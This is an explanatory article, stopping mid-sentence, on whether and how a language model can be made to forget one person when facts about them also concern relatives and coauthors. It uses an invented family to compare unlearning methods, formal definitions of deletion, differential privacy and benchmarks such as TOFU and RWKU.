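# Deleting one person from a language model when facts about them also concern other people

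## How a language model comes to know about people, and what a deletion request asks

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Companies build them from enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the public web. A good deal of that text is about particular people, including where they come from, whom they married and what they wrote. Some privacy laws, among them the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), let a person ask a company to erase information about them, which is commonly called the right to be forgotten. People in the EU have used this right against search engines since 2014, and they now send similar requests to the makers of language models. These requests are hard to carry out because a model contains no file on each person that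 an engineer could delete, and because many facts about one person are also facts about a husband, a daughter or a colleague, who may not have asked for anything to be erased.

In an invented case, Mara Lind, the requester (the usual term for the person who asks), wants an AI company to remove what its model holds about her. Her husband Tomas works at a shipyard, and they have two children, Iris and Erik. Her brother Jonas has published a memoir that describes an illness she had as a child, and a researcher named Wei once wrote a paper with her.

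### How the facts get in

A language model uses its weights, often billions of numbers, to calculate a probability for every possible next word from the words so far. A training program sets the weights by correcting them repeatedly. It takes a passage such as "Mara Lind's birthplace is Turku", gives the model every word but the last, and compares the model's probabilities with the actual last word. If "Turku" had a probability of one in a thousand, the program adjusts the weights slightly to make "Turku" more likely, then moves on to the next passage.

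A fact that appears on many pages shifts a model's weights in the same direction many times, while a single mention may leave hardly any trace. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) cites research showing that models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated often, and that larger models memorise more than smaller ones. The estimates it cites for the share of training text memorised word for word range from 0.1 to 10 percent. A model can learn Mara's birthplace without anyone intending it to. Developers can hardly do without this process, because it is also how a model learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

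Researchers have some idea of where a model stores such facts. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, traced the answers to questions about 100 subjects through a model's layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one word to another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's position separately. Disabling the feed-forward parts weakened the effect on the answer far more than disabling attention did. One common picture treats the feed-forward parts as a kind of lookup, where a name and a relation go in ("Mara Lind, birthplace") and the associated answer comes out ("Turku"). This picture is useful but limited, because facts about one person are spread across the model in different forms, and the weights that produce "Turku" also contribute to many unrelated answers.

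How much a model reveals about a person depends on how the question is worded. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) drew 200 people from the public database Wikidata, half with a large presence on the web and half with a small one. For basic facts such as occupation and place of birth, he tested whether a model ranked the true answer above 100 false ones, using eleven wordings of each statement. Under a strict count that required consistency across the wordings, Llama 3.1-8B scored 38.8 percent for the well-known people and 22.4 percent for the others. Under a lenient count that required only one successful wording, the rate for the well-known group passed 80 percent. Someone requesting deletion would presumably care about the lenient figure, since a single question can be enough to reveal a fact about her.

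There is less evidence about people with no Wikidata entry. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on everyday EU residents in studies with 303 participants. The model produced 11 of 50 personal features with at least 60 percent accuracy, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. Names are strong clues to gender and language, so some of this accuracy may come from guesswork rather than memory. Seventy-two percent of participants wanted control over what the model associated with their name.

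Much of the text behind these associations comes from people other than the person it describes. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) lists public records, social media content and breached data among the sources in training collections. Staufer and Morehouse add that people shared some of the personal data in web text by accident, temporarily, or with different expectations of privacy. Mara may never have posted anything. Her birthplace could come from a local newspaper, her marriage from Tomas's social media page, the illness from Jonas's book and its reviewers, and the paper from a journal's website. If the company removed everything she had written herself, almost all the text about her might remain.

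### What the request asks for

A search engine can comply with a removal request because its index connects words to documents. The operator cuts the connection between a name and a page, and the page stops appearing in searches for that name. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to delist web addresses, by a count Staufer cites, and 84 percent come from private individuals. A language model has no such index. Nothing in the weights points back to the newspaper or the memoir, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that engineers have no clean way to find and delete one contained piece of information there. (Whether the weights themselves count as personal data is a matter on which European regulators and scholars disagree.)

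Companies therefore make a narrower promise. OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a request to stop certain personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. Mara would have to supply the information, links to chats where it appears, proof of identity, and reasons why it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. OpenAI then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers, among other things, whether she has a public role, how old and how sensitive the information is, and whether it dates from her childhood. No listed factor covers relatives or coauthors whom the information also concerns.

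Bogen and colleagues distinguish suppression, which means keeping a fact out of a model's answers, from removal, which means taking it out of the model. Neither guarantees the other. A model can contain a fact that it never states. It can also produce a fact whose source the company has deleted, because other pages repeat it or because the model generalises from similar cases.

### Four ways to respond

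The most thorough response is to remove the chosen text from the training collection and train a new model from scratch, so that the deleted text cannot have influenced the result. Researchers often call this the gold standard, but Bogen and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks because retraining removes the influence of only the passages that someone has found. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) still describes retraining as very expensive, and Nolte and colleagues estimate that the energy alone for training a model can cost up to several million dollars. Under the GDPR, a company typically has one month to act, with a possible extension of two months. It could collect requests and retrain for many people at once, but new requests would keep arriving.

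Knowledge editing leaves most of the model unchanged and changes its answer to a chosen question, so that "Turku" becomes another city or simply "unknown". The new answer may not hold when the question is reworded. Nolte and colleagues edited GPT-J, a small older model, to give "Macron" as the last name of the president of the United States. The edited model gave the new answer to the original prompt, and its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower did not change, but it still answered "Trump" to a reworded question about the president.

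A name filter is a rule in the surrounding software that stops any answer containing "Mara Lind" before a user sees it. It leaves the model unchanged. To apply the rule, the company has to keep her name on a list, so it still holds some of the information the filter suppresses.

The remaining response, unlearning, changes the trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information, without retraining it from scratch. An unlearning method typically uses a forget set, which contains the facts or texts to remove, and a retain set, which contains those to preserve. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets out a strict standard, under which the changed model should be statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. Neither good behaviour on a finite list of test questions nor a refusal to answer establishes that a model meets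 this standard.

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set. Ordinary training lowers the model's error on a passage. Gradient ascent raises it, by adjusting the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{forget set}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, x for a prompt such as "Mara Lind's birthplace is", and y for the continuation "Turku". π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) is the probability the model gives y after x. The model's error on an example is the negative logarithm of this probability, so lowering the logarithm raises the error. If the probability of "Turku" falls from one half to one hundredth, the error rises from about 0.7 to about 4.6. 𝔼 is the average over the forget set.

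The error can grow without limit, so the method keeps pushing with much the same force after "Turku" has become very unlikely, and this damages everything else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general usefulness quickly drops to nothing and its answers turn into gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimization, compares the current probability of each unwanted answer with its probability under the original model. As the current probability falls well below the original one, the push on that example fades towards zero. They proved that, in a simplified mathematical setting, the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under their method. They also tested both methods on a model that had learned the biographies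 of 200 fictitious authors. Gradient ascent struggled to forget even a tenth of the material, while negative preference optimization, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, gave reasonable results when forgetting half of it.

That result is from 2024, on a language model that is now old. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, tried both methods on models that handle images as well as text, using 60 invented people. They tried to make one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, forget five of those people. Before unlearning, it answered 98.6 percent of direct questions about the five correctly. Afterwards, it still answered 91.9 percent correctly under gradient ascent and 97.1 percent under negative preference optimization. Its answers about the other 55 people stayed above 99 percent correct, so stronger unlearning might well have removed more about the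 five while making answers about the others less accurate.

### What belongs in the forget set

All these experiments began with a ready-made forget set, which Mara's request does not include. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) distinguish the target set, which is everything the model holds about a person, from the forget set that an engineer assembles, and they point out that nobody can list the target set in advance. As a workaround, they have the model generate and answer questions about the person, then keep the question-answer pairs that the model confirms consistently. Han and colleagues instead turn Wikidata entries into sentences.

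Wikidata stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Staufer defines personal data in a model as any such triple about a person that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover it. Written as triples, the facts around Mara fall into five kinds.

| Kind of fact | Facts around Mara |
|---|---|
| About her alone | (Mara, birthplace, Turku) |
| Relationship | (Mara, husband, Tomas); (Mara, child, Iris); (Mara, child, Erik) |
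| Joint work | (paper, authors, Mara and Wei) |
| Another person's account of her | (Mara, childhood illness, as told in Jonas's memoir) |
| About others | (Iris, father, Tomas); (Iris, brother, Erik); (Tomas, employer, a shipyard) |

Her birthplace goes into the forget set because it names nobody else. The facts about others go into the retain set. Tomas's job is what researchers call a neighbour, a fact closely linked to the requester but not meant to be forgotten. Erasing it would harm Tomas, who made no request. The family triples also go into the retain set, even though some of them can help a user work out a fact the company has deleted.

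Facts that link Mara to someone else don't fit cleanly into either kind. The triple (Mara, husband, Tomas) is also a fact about Tomas's wife. Putting it in the forget set removes his marriage from the model along with hers, but leaving it in the retain set means Mara doesn't get what she asked for. An engineer might try to block only the questions that begin with her name, but anyone could still find her by asking about Tomas. If the model also loses the facts linking Mara to her children, it will still have Iris's father and brother but not her mother. Iris might object to that, or she might be glad to have one fewer fact about herself in circulation.

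The paper has the opposite problem, because removing only Mara's name from the author list would falsely imply that Wei wrote it alone. Deleting the whole paper would deny Wei credit for co-writing it.

Two of OpenAI's factors favour Mara in the case of the memoir, because the passage is about health and about a child. Freedom of expression favours Jonas, because he was telling his own family's story. The company could remove only the illness and keep the fact that he wrote a memoir, but it would then have to decide how the model should answer when a reader asks what the book is about. If Mara says her brother described the illness incorrectly, OpenAI asks her for evidence and does not investigate disputed facts itself.

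Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem for photographs. They ask, but do not answer, whether a request to remove someone's images from a training collection should cover only pictures of that person alone, or also family photos that show other people, or even pictures where the person appears in the background.

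## What deletion can mean once other people have repeated the information

Computer scientists have proposed several exact definitions of deletion, which differ most over information that someone else has also written down. Under retraining equivalence, the model should be the same as if it had never been trained on the deleted texts. Under deletion-as-confidentiality, nobody should be able to tell that the requester ever gave the company anything. Deletion-as-control is more permissive, because it lets the company keep the results of whatever other people have already done with the requester's data.

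To test these definitions, suppose Mara posted on a public forum about her childhood illness. In the same posts, she mentioned that she was born in Turku and that Tomas works at a shipyard. Jonas's memoir describes the same illness. A company trained its model on both the posts and the memoir, and Mara now asks the company to delete her data.

### Retraining equivalence

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the passages, so two runs on the same text produce slightly different weights. The definition therefore compares probabilities over possible models. Write D for the whole training collection, F for the forget set, and D \ F for the collection without it. An unlearning method meets the standard if

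$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\mathrm{Train}(D), F),\ \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F)\big) \le \tau$$

Dist measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and τ is the largest permitted gap. If τ is zero, unlearning is exact.

F is a set of texts, so if it contains Mara's forum posts, D \ F still contains everything Jonas wrote, and a model retrained on D \ F can learn about the illness from him. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) accept this consequence in *Position*. They argue that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give the information if the remaining text contains it. A model that refused to discuss the illness would fail the test, because a retrained model would answer.

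In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) show how quickly copies of private information build up in ordinary conversation. In their example, Alice tells Bob something private by text message. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's reply, which repeats the information. Deleting their whole conversation still leaves another, without Alice, in which Bob tells someone else.

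The company could put more into the forget set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two aims that most researchers call by the same name in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of the listed examples, and would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole subject that the examples merely illustrate. The right comparison for unlearning is a model that never saw any text on the subject. In Mara's case, that model's training data would exclude the relevant pages of the memoir and the reviews that discuss them, so the company would be deleting Jonas's words at his sister's request.

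Deleting everything learned from a forget set of texts can also remove too much. If Mara's posts were the only place that mentioned Tomas's job, retraining the model without them would remove that information too. Engineers could try to remove only what is unique to the posts. *DUSK* (2025) is a benchmark that tests this with documents that state the same facts in different styles. Some facts appear only in the documents to be forgotten, and others also appear in documents to be kept. The methods it tested often did poorly at separating the two kinds of fact.

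Even real retraining can expose other people. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) removed some email addresses from the training text and trained again. The new models revealed addresses that the original had not. Random variation between training runs did not explain this, since five fresh models trained on the full text revealed fewer addresses. The proposed explanation is that removing the first group makes the next most strongly memorised addresses extractable. Retraining equivalence still counts this as successful deletion, because it defines the retrained model as the correct result.

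### Why most unlearning methods cannot promise to match retraining

Many practical methods are local, meaning they calculate changes to the weights from the forget set alone. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization are local unless engineers add training on the retain set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, found that such methods cannot in general match retraining if the model learned in several stages. Language models normally learn this way, starting with a large body of general text and moving on to smaller collections that teach them to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or solve problems.

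The proof is about gradient ascent on linear regression, a far simpler kind of model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent then pushes each model away from the forget set, with a force proportional to that model's current error. Because the errors differ, the pushes differ, and the models move further apart. If Δ<sub>t</sub> is the difference between their weights after t steps, then

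$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and M is a matrix that depends on the forget set and the step size. In the directions that affect predictions on the forget set, every step multiplies the gap by a factor greater than one. With a factor of 1.1, the gap would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. Both models are supposed to match the same retrained model, but at most one can do so once they are far enough apart.

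Yu and colleagues trained language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets, one of which consisted of refusals to answer unsafe questions. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last, and kept the other three datasets in the same order. Removing the refusals leaves the same training run in every case, so all four versions have the same target. One could object that models with different histories deserve different targets, but that does not apply to these experiments.

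The versions still responded very differently to the same unlearning procedure. Gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 when Llama 3.1-8B had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. Under negative preference optimization, the drops were 2.2 and 0.7. In a smaller test with six training orders, the researchers made a model unlearn one wording of an unsafe answer. A second wording of the same answer became much less likely in two of the orders, but not in the other four.

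None of these forget sets contained facts about people, so the figures give little indication of how hard it would be to remove Mara's birthplace. The theorem also does not cover methods that use the retain set, or companies that plan for deletion before training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* describes training procedures that let a company redo only part of the training and still guarantee the same result as full retraining.

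A newer theoretical result in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) explains why the forget set is not enough. If one training collection mentions Turku only in Mara's posts and another also mentions it in a newspaper, the two resulting models might still be identical. After the company deletes the posts, the first model should no longer associate Mara with Turku, but the second still should. A method that uses only the model and the deleted posts cannot distinguish the two cases. The paper gives a way to calculate how much a model must memorise about its training data to make such cases distinguishable. A company that wants to delete data using only the model and the forget set may therefore have to let its model memorise more about everyone.

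### Deletion-as-confidentiality

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, borrowed a technique from cryptography, comparing a real course of events with an imagined one. In the real course, the requester gives data to a company and later asks it to delete all of it. Everyone else, whom they call the environment, also deals with the company. In the imagined course, called the ideal execution, the requester stays silent throughout. The company complies if its memory and everything the environment has seen, taken together, have nearly the same probability distribution in both cases. Garg and colleagues call this approach "leave no trace".

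This idea was meant for services to which people send data directly. Applying it to a model trained on web text requires treating each text as a message from its author, so Mara counts as sending the forum posts and Jonas as sending the memoir.

Even under this strict test, the company may keep the memoir. Jonas grew up with Mara and remembers her illness, so he would write the same book, and the company would receive it, whether or not she ever posted on the forum. The company has to delete only the traces of Mara's own messages. Garg and colleagues add that a company must check identities so that only the person who submitted a piece of data can have it deleted, which would also stop Mara from withdrawing her brother's book.

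The answer is less clear if Jonas took details from Mara. The definition does not allow the requester to send any messages to the environment, so it assumes that nothing other people give the company depends on what she told them. Garg and colleagues justify this with an example. A company uses a secret formula to turn each user's real name into a pseudonym. One user opens a second account under her pseudonym, as if it were her name, and then deletes the first account. The second account still contains information about her real name, but the company has no way of knowing that the two are connected, so it would be unfair to blame the company for keeping it. The assumption is reasonable for strangers using a storage service but unrealistic for a brother and sister, who talk to each other. The definition does not cover a chapter that Jonas wrote after talking with Mara.

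Public information causes a further problem, which *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with a bulletin board. Alice posts a message and Bob reads it. In the ideal execution Alice never posts, so Bob sees nothing. Deleting the message cannot change what Bob has already read, so the real execution still differs from the ideal one. No working bulletin board can therefore meet the standard, however thoroughly it deletes. A chatbot has the same problem if it has ever told a user something it learned only from Mara's posts.

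Garg and colleagues offer a weaker definition of deletion for companies that share data with others who also delete on request, such as a small storage firm that rents space from a larger one. This helps when the data has gone to another company, but not when a reader remembers what the chatbot said.

### Deletion-as-control

Cohen and colleagues start from the observation that people post messages because they want others to see them. Their definition allows the company to use and display Alice's data freely until she asks the company to delete it. After that, the company's memory and behaviour may depend on her data only through the effects it has already had on other people.

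1. In the real execution, Alice, the company and everyone else interact as they like. Alice posts a message on the bulletin board, and Bob copies it and posts it again under his own name.
2. Alice asks for deletion. The company processes her request, and the execution stops. What matters from this run is the company's final state, meaning everything in its memory, and the full list of messages that other people sent to it.
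3. In the ideal execution, the company starts again without Alice. A dummy program replays the other people's messages exactly as they were, whatever the company answers. Bob's copy arrives again, although this time there is no original for him to have copied.
4. The company complies if its final state in the real execution is one that it could plausibly have reached in the ideal one.

Under deletion-as-confidentiality, the environment responds again in a world without the requester, so other people's messages may change. Here those messages stay fixed, even if Bob would not have written his without Alice.

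The word "plausibly" has an exact meaning, which depends on the random choices a computer system makes. Let R be the company's random choices in the real execution. A procedure called a simulator looks at R, at the other people's messages and at the company's final state, and proposes random choices R′ for the ideal execution. In the simplified definition, a company satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control if there is a single simulator for which, whatever Alice and everyone else do,

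$$R' \approx_{\varepsilon,\delta} R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr[\text{state}' = \text{state}] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where state and state′ are the company's final states in the real and ideal executions. The first condition means that no set of outcomes is more than e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely under one as under the other, apart from a small allowance δ. The simulator has to explain the company's state without Alice, and it may not do so by assuming an unusual run of luck.

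A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this works. A company stores a single bit, 0 or 1, which it sets by tossing a fair coin and flips whenever someone sends a signal. Alice sends one signal and then asks for deletion. Suppose the bit is now 1. It could have started at 0 and flipped when Alice sent her signal, or started at 1 with no signal from her. Both starts are equally likely, so the company complies perfectly even though it ignores her request.

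An ordinary bulletin board does have to delete Alice's posts, and it must store the remaining ones so that no gap or marker shows where hers used to be. It can keep Bob's copy. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with an earlier, looser proposal that would let a company keep any message somebody else had already read.

In Mara's case, the company must remove the influence of her forum posts but may keep the memoir, even if Jonas copied details from the posts. That seems sensible for a book, but less so if the chatbot itself spread the information. Suppose a user asked the chatbot about Mara last year and put the answer on a website. The page counts as something another person has done with her data, so the company may keep it in its training collection even though its own product was the source.

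Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition does not account for how much effort it takes to find the information. When a search engine delists a page, the information becomes harder to find, but other searches still lead to it. No existing formal definition covers this partial protection.

### Differential privacy, or complying in advance

The one-bit company could ignore Alice because chance had already hidden her effect. Differential privacy is a way to train a model so that randomness similarly hides the effect of every contribution. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any single record changes the probability that the trained model falls in any given set by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, plus δ. To achieve this, the training program limits how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise to every update.

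Cohen and colleagues proved that a company that trains a model this way and then deletes the training data satisfies deletion-as-control, even if it ignores every deletion request afterward. Training would have been about as likely to produce the same model without Mara's record, so there is almost nothing to undo. Such a model also satisfies deletion-as-confidentiality, because users can learn very little from it about any one record.

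Cohen and colleagues cite Thudi and co-authors, who argue that a definition of deletion is not well-defined if it allows a company to do nothing and claim success. Cohen and colleagues disagree, but they concede that the guarantee weakens as more people request deletion. If every contributor did so, a differentially private model would stay as capable as before, while a retrained one would have nothing left to learn from. They also think that differential privacy should not protect a company that collected its data without proper consent.

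Google trained a language model with one billion weights entirely in this way, with ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The researchers gave it the opening words of about a million passages from its training data and detected no case in which it continued with the original text or a close match. All the earlier Gemma models they compared, which did not use differential privacy, had memorised some passages. Training in this way also made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11 percent on a general knowledge test on which an ordinary Gemma model of the same size scored 40 percent, and the researchers compared its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

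VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not to a person or a fact. Some documents entered the training mix as many as seven times, and each repeated sequence counted as a separate record. In the simplest form of differential privacy, where δ is zero, the bound for k records is kε. With ε equal to 2, removing one record can change a probability by a factor of at most 7.4. For seven records, the maximum factor is over a million.

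This matters for Mara because her birthplace may appear in her own posts, in a newspaper and on Tomas's social media page. Each source can have a small effect on the model while together they teach it that she comes from Turku. Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn what many records have in common, and a widely repeated personal fact looks like any other common pattern. Brown and colleagues made this criticism in 2022, arguing that the method protects information with clear borders, whereas people constantly write about each other's private lives. Triantafillou and colleagues, who distinguish between removing an example and removing a subject, argue that removing the influence of one example from a differentially private model takes no work, but removing the subject would require substantial changes.

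### Which standard fits which fact

All of these definitions start from the texts someone contributed, while Mara's request is about the facts that concern her. The definitions fit her request well for some of the five kinds of fact around her and badly for others.

| Kind of fact | Standard that fits best | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| About her alone, such as her birthplace | Retraining equivalence, with every text that states the fact in the forget set | Turku goes, if engineers find all the sources |
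| Relationship, such as her marriage to Tomas | Deletion-as-control | Her own mentions of the marriage go; his stay |
| Joint work with Wei | Deletion-as-control, if the paper counts as Wei's contribution too | The paper stays, with both names on it |
| Jonas's account of her illness | Deletion-as-control | The memoir stays |
| About others, such as Tomas's job | Retraining equivalence, with only the passages about Mara in the forget set | The job stays, even if Mara was the only source |

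Two of these choices depend on how the company draws up the forget set. To delete the birthplace, the company has to include text beyond Mara's own posts. This is easier to justify than it is for the memoir, because the birthplace identifies nobody else. To preserve Tomas's job, the company has to split the posts, removing the sentences about Mara and keeping the one about the shipyard.

Deletion-as-confidentiality is missing from the table because other people have already seen or written all five kinds of fact. It would suit something Mara typed into a private chat with the company's product, as long as the company had not shown it to anyone or used it to train a model that others can query.

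Under deletion-as-control, Mara and Tomas each control only their own statements about the marriage. A user could still learn whom Mara married by asking about Tomas, so she gets little of what she wanted unless he also makes a request.

The paper Mara and Wei wrote together is the hardest to classify because the formal definitions treat each message as coming from one sender. Garg and colleagues do let the requester represent several people, but only if all of them want the data deleted.

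## Experiments in forgetting one named person

Experiments on forgetting people usually start from a name, whereas the formal definitions of deletion start from texts that somebody contributed. Researchers choose a person, try to remove all information about them from a trained model, then check what else the model has lost. Computer scientists call this entity-level unlearning, where an entity is anything with a name, such as a person, a company or a film.

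When a request covers a single sentence, an engineer knows exactly what to remove. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) points out that when the target is a person, it is not a single answer or an isolated fact. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this task significantly harder than removing chosen texts, because it also involves the links between entities. Someone has to decide which of those links belong to the person before unlearning begins.

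The simplest rule selects text by name. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the forget set as every training text that contains the target's name. If the target is Mara, the forget set would include "Tomas is married to Mara" but not "Tomas's wife comes from Turku." The paper accepts missing such indirect references in exchange for a precise boundary. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), the model generates triples about the target and the method removes them, so the marriage is removed if one of the triples includes it. Sun and colleagues base their scope on European and Californian privacy law. They try to remove what is specific to one person and preserve unrelated knowledge, but Mara's marriage fits neither category because it concerns both her and Tomas.

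### Invented authors

*TOFU* (2024), the oldest of the widely used tests, uses 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote their profiles, each with 20 questions and answers. The prompt supplied details such as the author's birthplace, genre and parents' occupations, and required the questions to include the author's full name. Researchers train a model on all 200 profiles and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors, as *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) describes. The other authors form the retain set. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else, and researchers can train a second model without the forgotten authors for an exact comparison.

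TOFU puts each author's whole profile in either the forget set or the retain set. If Mara's profile were in the forget set and Tomas's in the retain set, a successful method would have to erase and preserve the same fact, their marriage, because questions about it would appear in both sets. TOFU avoids this conflict because GPT-4 wrote each profile from its own list of details, and nothing in the prompt makes one author a relative of another. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) still counts the remaining authors as "neighbouring knowledge", although they resemble the forgotten author without having any connection to him or her.

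The only relatives in the prompt are the parents, whose occupations go into the forget set with the rest of the profile. One author, Hina Ameen, has a father who is a real estate agent and a mother who is a doctor. In a case study in *UnlearningSoup* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-7B was trained to forget 5 percent of the authors, including her. After a variant of negative preference optimization, it answered that her father was a doctor and her mother a locksmith. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) asked a smaller model, Llama 3.2-1B, the same question after training it to prefer refusals, and it answered that it wasn't sure. If the family were real, Qwen's answer would be a false statement about two people who had not requested any deletion.

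TOFU remains in heavy use. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

### How much depends on the forget set

The model learned about each TOFU author only from 20 question-answer pairs, so Ma and colleagues could use the benchmark to measure how much the choice of forget set matters. They ran five algorithms on Llama 2 7B, first with those 20 pairs and then with 20 pairs that the model generated when questioned. A company that receives Mara's request would have only the model-generated kind.

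The algorithms were gradient ascent and four methods that also use a retain set. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent, while KL minimization adds a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on that set. Preference optimization trains the model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know". The fourth method combines negative preference optimization with ordinary training on the retain set.

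Ma and colleagues scored forgetting with a statistical test that compares the changed model with one trained without data about the author. The score is a p-value, and a high value means there was little evidence of a difference between the two models. Negative preference optimization had the highest score of the five methods with the full set (0.53) but the lowest with the self-produced set (0.09). Scores also fell for gradient difference (from 0.36 to 0.12), KL minimization (from 0.24 to 0.10), and gradient ascent (from 0.17 to 0.10).

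Preference optimization's score hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.28, but the method had mostly taught the model to refuse. With the full set, the model's own answers shared almost no words with the correct ones, but it still picked the correct answer from a list 51.5 percent of the time, down from 65.5 percent before.

To find out why the self-produced sets did worse, Ma and colleagues replaced some of the self-produced pairs with true ones, keeping the total at 20. For most algorithms, forgetting improved as the set covered more of what the model knew, and general ability stayed about the same. Making the self-produced set larger also improved forgetting but damaged general ability under every algorithm except preference optimization.

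These experiments show little about relatives, because the retain set consisted of trivia questions. They probably also make unlearning look easier than it is. Ma and colleagues found that people are easier to remove from a model if it learned about them in a late round of extra training rather than in its original training. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) avoids TOFU for a similar reason.

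### Famous people and the facts around them

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real people about whom models can already answer questions. Jin and colleagues ranked a list of famous people by Wikipedia page views and kept the top 200 as targets. An unlearning method gets only a target's name and a short description, with no forget set or retain set. Afterwards, the model answers questions from a pool of 13,131 about the targets and 11,379 about their neighbours. To find neighbours, Jin and colleagues followed the links on each target's Wikipedia page and filtered the results by popularity and with GPT-4.

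They illustrate their boundary with Stephen King. A model that has forgotten him should no longer be able to answer who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still be able to answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Some of the questions about targets, called reverse queries, give facts about the target and ask for the name. By this logic, if Mara asks to be forgotten, the forget set includes both "Who is Mara's husband?" and "Who is Tomas's wife?", while a question about Tomas's job belongs with the neighbours. The forget set also includes "Who is Iris's mother?" and "Who wrote the paper with Wei?", regardless of what Iris and Wei might prefer.

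RWKU grades an answer by ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest sequence of words it shares with the correct answer, in the same order, divided by the length of the correct answer. Jin and colleagues tested forgetting one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. Before unlearning, Llama 3 8B scored 79.6 percent on the targets and 90.7 percent on their neighbours. Negative preference optimization lowered these scores to 26.2 and 72.6 percent, and gradient ascent to 41.9 and 79.0 percent.

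Both of those methods adjusted all the model's weights. A technique called LoRA takes less compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. When negative preference optimization was used with LoRA, the model scored 86.7 percent on the neighbours, much higher than when all the weights were adjusted, but it still scored 69.7 percent on the people it was supposed to forget.

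Jin and colleagues also tried instructing the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. The score on the targets fell to 12.8 percent, the lowest of any method, but the score on neighbours also fell, to 55.7 percent, even though no weights had changed. The instruction worked much less well on the smaller Phi-3, whose score on the targets fell only from 51.8 to 36.0 percent.

The choice of training text affected the neighbours too. In the main experiments, the forget set consisted of descriptions of the target that the model had written itself. When gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B used Wikipedia text about the target instead, it removed about as much, but the neighbour score fell to 68.1 percent rather than 79.0. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia passages contain much irrelevant material. A newspaper article about Mara would pose the same risk if half of it were about Tomas.

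A company would also have to handle more than one request. When Jin and colleagues tried to make the model forget 30 people at once, gradient ascent began to destroy the model. Negative preference optimization failed to remove groups of people without damaging the model's other knowledge.

*OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) used neighbours in the training itself. Its dataset, ELUDe, has 20 targets from Wikipedia's most popular pages. Each target's neighbours are the ten people with the most viewed pages among those whose pages link to the target's and are linked from it. Some people neighbour several targets, so there are 144 different neighbours. GPT-4o turned every paragraph about a target into questions for the forget set, and every paragraph about a neighbour into questions for the retain set.

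Choi and colleagues assume that the forget set and the retain set don't overlap. But if two people's pages link to each other, the fact that connects them is often on both. "Tomas is married to Mara" would enter the forget set from Mara's page and the retain set from Tomas's, so training would push the model to both forget and retain the same fact.

Their method, Opt-Out, minimises the sum of three terms:

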